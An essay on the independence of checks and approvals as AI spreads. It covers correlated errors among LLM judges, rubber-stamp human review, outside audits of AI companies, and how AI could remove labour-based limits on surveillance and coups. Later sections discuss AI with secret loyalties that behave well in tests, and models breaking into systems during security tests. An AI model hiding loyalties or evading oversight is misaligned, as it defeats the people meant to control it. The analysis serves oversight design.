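Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the public HELM leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

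These percentages describe which wrong answer two models choose, not how often both are wrong, so they are not values of ρ. Two models may also choose the same wrong answer simply because it seems plausible. A yes-or-no approval has only one wrong answer, so two reviewers who are both wrong always agree.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Each firm used a model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the agreement between models was error. But rejections by 20 firms still represented far fewer than 20 independent judgments of an applicant.

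More capable models seem to share more of their mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) sorted 130 open models by accuracy and compared each with similarly accurate models from other developers. Similarity rose with capability, even after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for developer and other shared features.

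Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama was the better model, scoring 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B. All nine judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. If a benefits office's AI checker resembles the applicants' chatbot, the office may therefore be more lenient than it realises.

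Developers have since replaced most of the models in those two studies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, by having each judge which of two responses was better for 400 pairs. They were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Five small open models on the same task were less accurate, at 66%, but their errors were also less correlated, at 0.20.

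Some of the 0.56 correlation, though probably not most of it, may come from errors in the answer key, because two judges that both judge a mislabelled pair correctly are both marked wrong. If the key were wrong for 2% of pairs, two judges that each really erred 6% of the time, independently of each other, would appear to have errors correlated at about 0.2. Hossain and colleagues found that adding errors to the key hardly changed the correlation among their weaker judges, but such errors matter more for judges that make few mistakes.

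### Does a model from another company help?

A common precaution is to have one company's model check another's. Hossain and colleagues found little support for this among strong models. Errors by strong models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 for different versions of Google's Gemini.

Gorbett and colleagues tested the precaution on 15 open models from five families, using claims known to be true or false. Their main comparison used *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims with one kind of probe, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models mattered a great deal,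 but whether they came from different families was a poor guide to a pair's rate.

Larger panels have the same weakness. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2. However many such judges joined the panel, it could never be worth more than about 2.6. All nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have done so on fewer than one. Even when the nine were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time.

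Kohli chose many items on which people disagree, and the models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old. The panel did no better than its best member, but a panel can do better. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns labels for online products, 21 judges together outperformed every individual judge, even though they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them.

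Mixing strong and weak models makes a panel more independent but not necessarily more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six strong ones, the panel went from the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes to 3.8, and its accuracy rose from 90% to 91.5%. The three strongest models alone were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes but were right 93.3% of the time.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) studied something closer to everyday review. It used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, each with five planted errors. Over 900 sessions, Song compared reviews by the same model with reviews by GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models.

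One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). But GPT-5.4 alone also found 64, so much of the gain may have come from a better reviewer. Song found no significant advantage for the mixed pair over two reviews by GPT-5.4, and a lightweight Gemini model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

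Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have had about 54 misses in common, but they had 65, which gives an estimated correlation (ρ) of about 0.31. This estimate is rough, because Song matched findings to errors with an automatic keyword method that nobody checked by hand. The method may have given Claude too little credit, since the planted errors were described in Korean while many of Claude's reviews were in English. The 56.7% also comes from one of the better combinations of sessions.

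Given these studies, it is unsafe to treat two AI reviews as independent. A second AI review is still worth having if the model is good at the task, but the name of the model's maker is a poor guide to whether it is.

### When people stop checking

A human approver seems to solve the problem if that person actually examines the case. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects in 2025, covering 11,429 reviews. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers' latest reviews also had 22% fewer comments on specific lines than their earliest.

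The agents may have improved, in which case more approvals and fewer comments would be sensible. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and accept that they cannot rule this out. They have evidence against some other explanations. The changes did not get smaller. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The people whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most, which could mean that they scrutinized the code less or that they found less to complain about.

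People who use AI agents on their own computers get many requests for permission. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that the user's review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in one session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. For instance, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but accepting it approves whatever code the script contains. Because the reports cover only cases that went wrong, they can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

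Academic peer review has the same problem, and reviewers can hand over the writing to AI as well as the reading. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated that language models had written or substantially changed 6.5% to 16.9% of the text of reviews at several AI conferences. In late 2025, Pangram Labs, which sells an AI detector, classified 21% of the reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference as entirely AI-written. At that rate, if reviewers decide independently whether to use AI, a paper with three reviews under three different names has about an 11% chance that AI wrote at least two of them.

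Such reviews may also share a bias. Song cites a 2025 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that AI-written reviews focused on technical validity and overlooked novelty, compared with reviews by human experts. The editor might see three favourable reports and not notice that nobody had considered whether the work was new.

### How volume turns approval into a formality

Even a diligent, skeptical approver can stop checking. Refusing usually takes more work than approving, because a refusal needs reasons and may lead to an appeal. Suppose an official works 40 hours a week on 100 files, of which 10 are bad. Checking a file takes 20 minutes, and writing a refusal takes another 40. The official has just enough time to check every file and refuse the 10 bad ones.

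Now 300 files arrive each week, 30 of them bad, and a manager insists that the official finish them all. The official has the same powers, skill and honesty as before, but has time to check only about 91 files and signs the other 209 unread, at one minute each. The official refuses about nine of the bad files and approves the other 21.

Large AI companies already have too many transcripts for people to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. A first scan covered about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Reading the flagged transcripts at one minute each would take a person about 77 working years.

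An earlier, smaller search, also done by AI, had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic found the gap in August 2026 while gathering files to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Those files led Anthropic to a fourth incident. One case cannot show how often this happens, but preparing evidence for an outsider made the company recheck material its own search had missed.

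### Outside review of AI companies

METR's work at Anthropic shows how an outside reviewer can be independent in some ways and not in others. Anthropic had METR review *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covers the risk that the company's models might act against people's wishes. The report was released with METR's review and an internal one. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers similar ground in more detail.

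The August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A model might well find gaps in an argument, but Anthropic trained Claude, and Claude is closely related to the systems whose risks the report assesses.

METR published reviews of different parts of the report in October and November, under different terms. The October terms are in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The November terms are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is about how much AI speeds up the company's research.

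| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence METR saw | The company's internal report only | The private report and extensive other non-public data |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | To veto publication or redact any part | To redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

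Jurkovic and colleagues agreed in October that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than the company's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing this and did not. Readers still had to trust that this veto had not made the reviewers more cautious.

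The better access in November changed what METR could conclude. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private report gave a best estimate of just under two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

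However, outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other AI developers. That may be a good reason, but the redactions left the public with less to examine, even though the evaluator had more information of its own.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators too, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra, who took part in a METR investigation of an incident at OpenAI, accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

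Anthropic has also given METR a more permanent place within the company. On 15 October, it announced that it had begun to give six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and had provided them with company hardware and desks (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties could not legally act as an auditor, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted METR.

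METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, which is some evidence that its ties to the company have not silenced it, though nobody knows what a reviewer with weaker ties would have written. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can criticise a model's release but cannot prevent it. Its review counts as an approval only if a law or a binding contract makes the release depend on it.

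### Reviewers whom the company can dismiss

A company's safety staff have better information than most outsiders, but the company employs them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust", said an investigation had found that the three broke policies on handling sensitive information, and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

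The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was the job. All three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public record does not settle who is right. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, and an employee who reports problems to an outside evaluator needs protection. When the company alone investigates and decides, colleagues cannot easily tell a justified dismissal from retaliation, and either may make them more careful about what they say.

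Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. These dates implement the voluntary commitments in the White House accord of 29 September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the hiring deadline, so some auditors may start before they know which standards to apply. The companies also appoint the auditors who review them and control those auditors' incentives.

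### Give the second reviewer different evidence

If a drainage report contains a false measurement, two excellent reviewers who read only the report will both accept it, whether they are people or AI models from different companies. An inspector with a pressure gauge may catch it. Giving a second reviewer different evidence can therefore reveal mistakes that using a different model often would not.

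The reviewer also needs the evidence in a usable form. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment with people who approved or refused actions by AI agents. An action can look harmless by itself and still complete something forbidden. For example, an agent might be allowed to read customer records and send email, but not to email customer records to a stranger. Giving reviewers the relevant history accounted for most of the fall in unsafe approvals. Software that also worked out the action's consequence was associated with a further fall and faster decisions, though the size of that effect is very uncertain.

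The reviewer also has to trust such a summary, and a confident but wrong one could mislead everyone who reads it. The paper therefore recommends linking every statement to evidence the reviewer can inspect and marking where information is missing. Reviewers with the summary also refused harmless requests slightly more often, so an office should count mistaken refusals as well as mistaken approvals.

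### Judge first, then look at the AI's answer

People who see a recommendation before they form a view may only look for reasons to agree. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people followed wrong AI advice less often when the design made them think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the advice. People also disliked the most effective designs most. AI reviewers may have a similar weakness. Song describes an earlier pilot in which models at later stages of a review could see earlier models' conclusions and merely confirmed them, though the pilot was small and nobody else has repeated it.

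Judging a file before seeing the AI's answer takes officials as much work as reviewing it without AI, so a busy office cannot do this for every file. It could do it for a random tenth and compare the officials' first answers with the AI's. If they often disagreed, the office would have reason to distrust its quick approvals of the other files.

### Plant errors

An office can test whether its reviewers are still checking by adding files with known errors and withdrawing any that get approved. In the example of the official with 300 files, reading 91 of them would catch about 30% of the planted errors, which would show the office that most of its approvals meant little. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of cases with trusted answers to find which mistakes AI judges share.

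Measuring how often two reviewers miss the same error takes many more planted errors than measuring how often either one misses an error. If each reviewer misses 10% of 20 planted errors, both would miss an average of 0.2 if their misses were independent and 0.7 if their misses had a correlation of 0.3. No office could detect that difference. With 1,000 planted errors, the averages are 10 and 37. An AI reviewer can check that many in an afternoon, but doing so would add heavily to a human reviewer's workload.

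The planted errors must also resemble real ones. Reviewers who learn to spot a misspelt company name may still miss a plausible invoice for work that nobody did.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to check for shared errors without knowing the correct answers. The office asks each model about a statement and its opposite, such as "the payment is within the budget" and "the payment exceeds the budget". If both models accept both statements, they must have shared an error. But the check misses errors from models that answer consistently, which are the models an office would most want to use.

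### Protect appointment and pay

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Industrial plants there chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, and these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

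The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Pollution is also easier to measure than the risk from an AI model, and an auditor with the right incentives still needs a sound method. But the White House accord seems likely to produce the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, in which the audited company picks and pays the auditor. The companies could instead pay into a common fund and let a public body assign the auditors for fixed terms. Requiring an outside panel to confirm any dismissal would give safety staff inside a company similar independence.

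### Two people for a biometric match

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses AI to identify people remotely, for example by their faces, may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. EU or national law can lift the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, which would remove the safeguard from some of the decisions that can hurt people most.

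Requiring two officers to confirm a facial recognition match separately helps keep one from influencing the other, but both can still make the same mistake. A system that searches millions of faces returns the ones most like the suspect's, so its wrong matches tend to be convincing lookalikes, and two officers comparing the same pair of photographs are then likely to both be fooled. The rule would protect people better if one officer compared the faces and the other, without seeing the first officer's answer, checked whether the person could have been at the scene at the time.

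## Which limits on power depended on needing many people?

The EU's rule on biometric matches specifies who must agree. Other checks on power exist only because a task takes so many workers that a leader cannot count on all of them. A police chief who wants a political rival followed day and night needs a team of officers. No rule requires their approval, but any of them may object, tell a newspaper, work slowly or refuse.

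This check comes from the effort a task demands, but it works like independent approval because the people needed to do the work can refuse. If software carries out the orders instead, the people who might have objected are no longer involved. A review of the rules alone would miss this change, because no rule created the check.

A formula shows why numbers matter. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of exposing a plan, the chance that at least one of them does is

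1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose a president wants the tax office to audit 1,000 critics, and each audit takes 40 hours. That is a year's work for about 22 inspectors. If AI reads the tax returns, two people might be enough.

| People who know of the plan | Chance of exposure if *p* is 1% | Chance of exposure if *p* is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 10% |
| 22 | 20% | 68% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The figures for larger groups are too high if the president picks loyal inspectors or frightens all of them at once. The formula also fits leaks better than refusals, because one leak can expose a plan, but a manager can replace one inspector who refuses. Refusal works only when many people refuse or replacements are scarce.

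### Why long surveillance used to be rare

In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, Surden (2007) argues that society often relies on the difficulty of doing something to prevent what it would otherwise have to forbid. Court files, for example, have long contained bank details and social security numbers. When the files were on paper, a snoop had to visit the records office, request the files and read through thousands of pages. Few people bothered, so legislators had little reason to pass a law against it. Searchable court websites removed the need for this work, so it no longer protected those details.

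Surden uses the term "structural rights" for protections that exist because an act is difficult or expensive. They can be stronger than legal protections, because a law only threatens a penalty afterwards, while enough difficulty prevents the act. But a new technology can remove them suddenly, without a vote. Surden therefore advises policymakers to identify interests that have no other protection, and to decide whether to protect them by law before the technology spreads.

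The US Supreme Court considered the loss of such a limit in *United States v. Jones* (2012). Police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. All nine justices found that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. The majority relied on the physical act of attaching the device. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, relied on the length of the tracking.

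Before computers, Alito wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching a car constantly for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, which only an unusually important investigation could have justified. He accepted short-term tracking on public streets, and said only that the police had crossed the line at some point before four weeks.

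Alito's opinion gave no cost figures, but Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what federal agents would spend to follow one car secretly and without a break.

| Method | Cost of 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars with one agent each | $184,800 | $275 |
| Radio beeper, followed by two agents in a car | $70,760 | $105.30 |
| GPS device | $240 | $0.36 |
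| Location data from a phone company | $30 to $2,800 | $0.04 to $4.17 |

These estimates put an agent's time at $50 an hour, including benefits, and the running cost of a car at $5 an hour. Following a suspect secretly takes about five cars, because the suspect can notice or lose a single one. A beeper reduces the team to two agents, but they still have to follow the signal by car. A GPS device has a monthly fee of about $40 and takes four hours of agents' time to fit and remove, but nobody has to be on duty while it is tracking. The estimates leave out the price of equipment.

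Bankston and Soltani suggest that a new technique should count as a search if it makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper. Tracking a car with a beeper was only 2.6 times cheaper than following it with five cars, while GPS was almost 300 times cheaper than a beeper. The rule fits the Supreme Court's decisions, since the Court allowed police to follow beepers on public roads in the 1980s.

The rule fits Alito's reasoning less well. On these figures, GPS becomes ten times cheaper than a beeper after about 21 hours, so the rule would cover almost any full day of tracking. The result also depends on which earlier method is used for comparison. Three inventions that each cut the cost to a fifth would together make surveillance 125 times cheaper, but none would pass the tenfold threshold when compared with the method just before it. Bankston and Soltani admit that the tenfold line is somewhat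 arbitrary.

Their figures also show how many people would know about the surveillance. The FBI had about 3,000 GPS devices in use when the Court ruled. Secretly following that many cars would take 15,000 agents on duty at every moment, more than the 13,785 the FBI had in all. With agents working their usual 50 hours a week, round-the-clock coverage would take about 50,000 agents, or 17 for each car, while fitting a GPS device takes two.

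The cost of labour does not prevent mass surveillance by a government willing to pay it. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, roughly one for every 180 residents, and a large network of informers. The need for many people restrained police forces with ordinary budgets far more than it restrained a dictatorship built around surveillance.

### When software watches the footage

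Bankston and Soltani also left out the cost of reviewing what the police collect. For video, that cost used to be enormous. A city with 1,000 cameras records 24,000 hours of video a day, and watching it all at normal speed would take 3,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Few cities could have employed that many, so most footage went unwatched unless someone reported a crime.

AI removes much of this labour. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* examines the use of AI in police "real-time crime centers". It argues that existing law leaves open whether this video analysis is a search, but that the reasoning in *Jones* and in a 2018 decision on phone location records should lead courts to treat it as one.

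In an interview with Software Engineering Daily (2025), a lawyer from the Institute for Justice, which litigates for civil liberties, described a lawsuit in Norfolk, Virginia, by residents who objected to police tracking their vehicles and logging their movements for a month at a time. Virginia had hardly any law on such systems at the time. The police department's own policy required a law enforcement purpose, but each officer decided what counted as one.

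The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, reports that officers across the United States have faced investigation and prosecution for using location databases to stalk former partners and harass other people. It objects that audit logs only record such abuse after it has happened. These cases do not show how common the abuse is, but they do show a kind of abuse that the labour of following someone used to prevent. An officer who wanted to track a former partner for a month once had to do it alone, and badly, or persuade colleagues to help, whereas an officer with a database needs no help.

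### Taking power with fewer people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies similar reasoning to the seizure of a state. They argue that even dictators have needed soldiers to fight, officials to govern and workers to keep the economy running. These people can refuse or expose illegitimate orders, and a leader has to earn and keep their loyalty. If AI systems and robots could replace them, a leader could seize power with very few human supporters, or none. Strikes would also lose their force, because the new ruler could replace the strikers.

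The argument requires AI that obeys the leader above the law, and Forethought does not think this would happen by default. But a head of state who commands the armed forces has a legitimate reason to demand obedient systems. Developers might train a military system to follow both the law and the commander without deciding which takes priority. In a war or other emergency, officials might deploy it before anyone had tested what it does when the commander's orders break the law.

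A leader could also gain a great deal of power without a coup. Governments often have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a government could enforce minor rules against every opponent while ignoring the same offences by its friends.

Coup plotters need other people's help, but they have often found enough of it. Forethought cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions, as long as the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies, which Forethought attributes to soldiers being loyal to democratic institutions and expecting other soldiers to be loyal too.

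Individual cases show how refusal works, but not how often it has stopped an abuse. A reliable count would be hard to make because a leader who expects soldiers to refuse may never give the order.

In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy resigned instead. The next official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox the same evening, but the refusals alerted the public. Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor and resigned the following August.

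In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Lawmakers got into the building and voted within hours to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the next April, it credited citizens' resistance and the passive way soldiers and police had carried out their orders. By acting slowly, the soldiers and police gave parliament time to vote, which a force of obedient machines might not have done.

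Resistance mattered in these two well-known cases, but large human workforces have also carried out many abuses. The need for people is therefore an unreliable safeguard, though losing it could still be dangerous.

The safeguard will not disappear from every task at once. Making arrests and occupying a ministry still take people, but reading messages, choosing whom to investigate and drafting charges take far fewer than they used to. Forethought's analysis concerns AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, including robots that can replace soldiers. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could eventually cost less than $1, but robots would first have to improve a great deal.

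Automating only the desk work can still weaken the check provided by the people who remain. In the example of the president's critics, an inspector who read dozens of the files might notice that every taxpayer had criticised the president, but a police officer who arrests one of them sees only a single warrant that looks much like any other.

### What officials do with their discretion

In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, December 2025), the law professor Michael Livermore argues that liberal democracy depends on officials who challenge their superiors, demand reasons and delay decisions they oppose. Even an elected government should meet some of this resistance, because it guards against hasty or tyrannical decisions. Automated systems offer "no one to persuade". A caseworker can respond to a disabled claimant's circumstances, and a permit official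 can consider neighbours' informal complaints, even where a fixed procedure might not allow it.

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue more broadly that AI systems erode expertise, short-circuit decision-making and isolate people from one another, and so damage institutions such as courts, universities and the press. The isolation matters most here because officials often decide to object after talking to a colleague, and someone who works only with AI agents has fewer colleagues to ask. Hartzog and Silbey's prediction that AI is likely to destroy these institutions goes much further, and would need evidence from institutions that have already automated much of their work.

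Discretion also protects officials who abuse it. In the American South, county registrars used their discretion in judging literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended the tests in much of the region and allowed federal examiners to register voters instead. Many Southern officials also spent years obstructing court orders to desegregate schools. They argued with their superiors and delayed decisions they opposed, as Livermore wants officials to be able to do, and the result was injustice.

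Livermore accepts part of this objection. Albania plans to prevent corruption by having an AI system choose the winners of all public contracts, which are worth more than a billion dollars a year. Livermore thinks this may be defensible, but warns that officials also use contracts to bring new communities into politics, and that an algorithm may not be able to tell this from favouritism. Honest bidders from outside those communities might also see little difference between the two. Livermore also acknowledges that the random assignment of a prosecutor or judge in a criminal case can decide whether a defendant gets years in prison or supervised release.

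Discretion matters most where a wrongful order would be hard to undo and the victim could not easily challenge it, as with arrests or the use of force. It matters less where officials apply clear criteria and a losing party can appeal, as with most contracts. A government could automate the scoring of bids without automating the police.

### Writing the check into law

If the need for labour no longer restrains power, legislators can require formal approval instead. Surveillance warrants, for example, require the police to persuade a judge, who can refuse however cheap the technology is. After *Jones*, the FBI said it had to get warrants for its 3,000 GPS devices or switch them off.

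A warrant requirement can also be more precise than a limit that relies on time and effort. As Surden points out, difficulty prevents useful acts along with harmful ones. Paper files made it hard to collect strangers' bank details, but they also made it hard for a researcher to study how courts treat debtors. A law can forbid collecting the details and still allow the research. But an officer with database access can break that law in seconds, whereas nobody could secretly tail 3,000 cars without many helpers.

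Legislators could also restore some of the old difficulty. Ohm and Frankle urge regulators to require deliberate inefficiency in software where it protects values such as fairness and trust. A police database could, for instance, limit each officer to 20 searches a day and require a code from a judge to show more than a week of anyone's movements. The search limit would hinder mass surveillance more than it would hinder an officer stalking one person, who may need only one search a day.

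Forethought proposes that no single person should control enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Each human officer could command only a small group of machines, or large groups could need several officials' approval before acting on an order, perhaps with a court able to veto it.

A leader may be able to choose one compliant judge or general as a formal approver, but can hardly choose thousands of employees one by one. Approvers can also stop checking, as the reviewers of AI-written code may have done. Livermore warns that "isolated workers in cubicles clicking 'approve'" would keep only formal control. An approver also sees only what the leader submits, while a clerk may come across a plan that nobody meant to submit for approval.

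An outside body could notice some of what clerks used to notice. If the tax office had to send a court or parliamentary committee its complete record of whom its AI selected and why, that body could see that all 1,000 taxpayers were critics. This would work only if the office could not edit the record and the outside body had the time and tools to study it.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Another proposal is to build the refusal into the AI. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in government and other high-stakes work should be loyal to the people they serve only within the law. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which would obey the law only when breaking it might get those people into trouble.

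In one example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, and the prisoner loses their eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will usually pay the damages. If an AI system running the prison did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the AI is not a legal person, the medical staff were deceived, and some states are immune from such lawsuits. An AI warden would also lack a human warden's fear of punishment.

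Because lawsuits against governments are often weak, O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require tests of AI agents before deployment. An agent that did not reliably follow the law could not take certain government jobs, much as a criminal record bars people from some of them. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that the agent must obey the law even when instructed to break it.

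The proposal has an advantage over relying on human staff, who refuse unpredictably and sometimes refuse lawful orders. A well-designed AI could carry out a lawful policy that its human predecessors would have obstructed, and still refuse to help with a coup. If it worked, every copy would refuse at once, so the leader could not do as Nixon did and move on to the next official in line.

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods give no strong guarantee that an advanced agent will follow the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines this difficulty along with the legal one of giving duties to something that is not a legal person. Tests may not provide a guarantee either. Forethought warns that an AI with a secret loyalty could behave perfectly in tests and serve its hidden master later.

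Even an AI that can refuse may not be an independent check, because whoever trains it decides what it refuses. A company could keep a version without the safeguards for its own use, and a government could demand one. All copies of a model also share the same disposition. If a thousand clerks each have an independent 1% chance of exposing a plot, at least one of them will almost certainly expose it, but the chance stays at 1% with a thousand copies of a model that all act the same way.

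Whoever controls when an AI refuses also controls what the law means when it is unclear. Forethought considers three ways to settle such cases and finds a danger in each. If the AI follows the intentions of the people who wrote its rules, those people gain hidden power. If it defers to a committee, the committee could use that authority to take over. If it interprets the text itself, someone may find a loophole. Forethought recommends testing as many strange cases as possible in advance.

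Governments can reduce this dependence on one maker by buying from several independent suppliers, having outsiders test each system, and giving different officials control over different systems. The systems would also need to fail in different ways, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Contracts can also help, because a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own, but a government willing to break the law may also be willing to threaten the supplier.

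Law-following AI would replace only part of the check that staff used to provide, because many abuses are legal. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an agent can follow the law and still act immorally. If the law lets the tax office choose freely whom to audit, a law-following AI may audit all 1,000 critics, while a human inspector might have called a journalist. Legislators could prevent this abuse by requiring the office to choose most audits at random and get outside approval for the rest, but only if they anticipated it.
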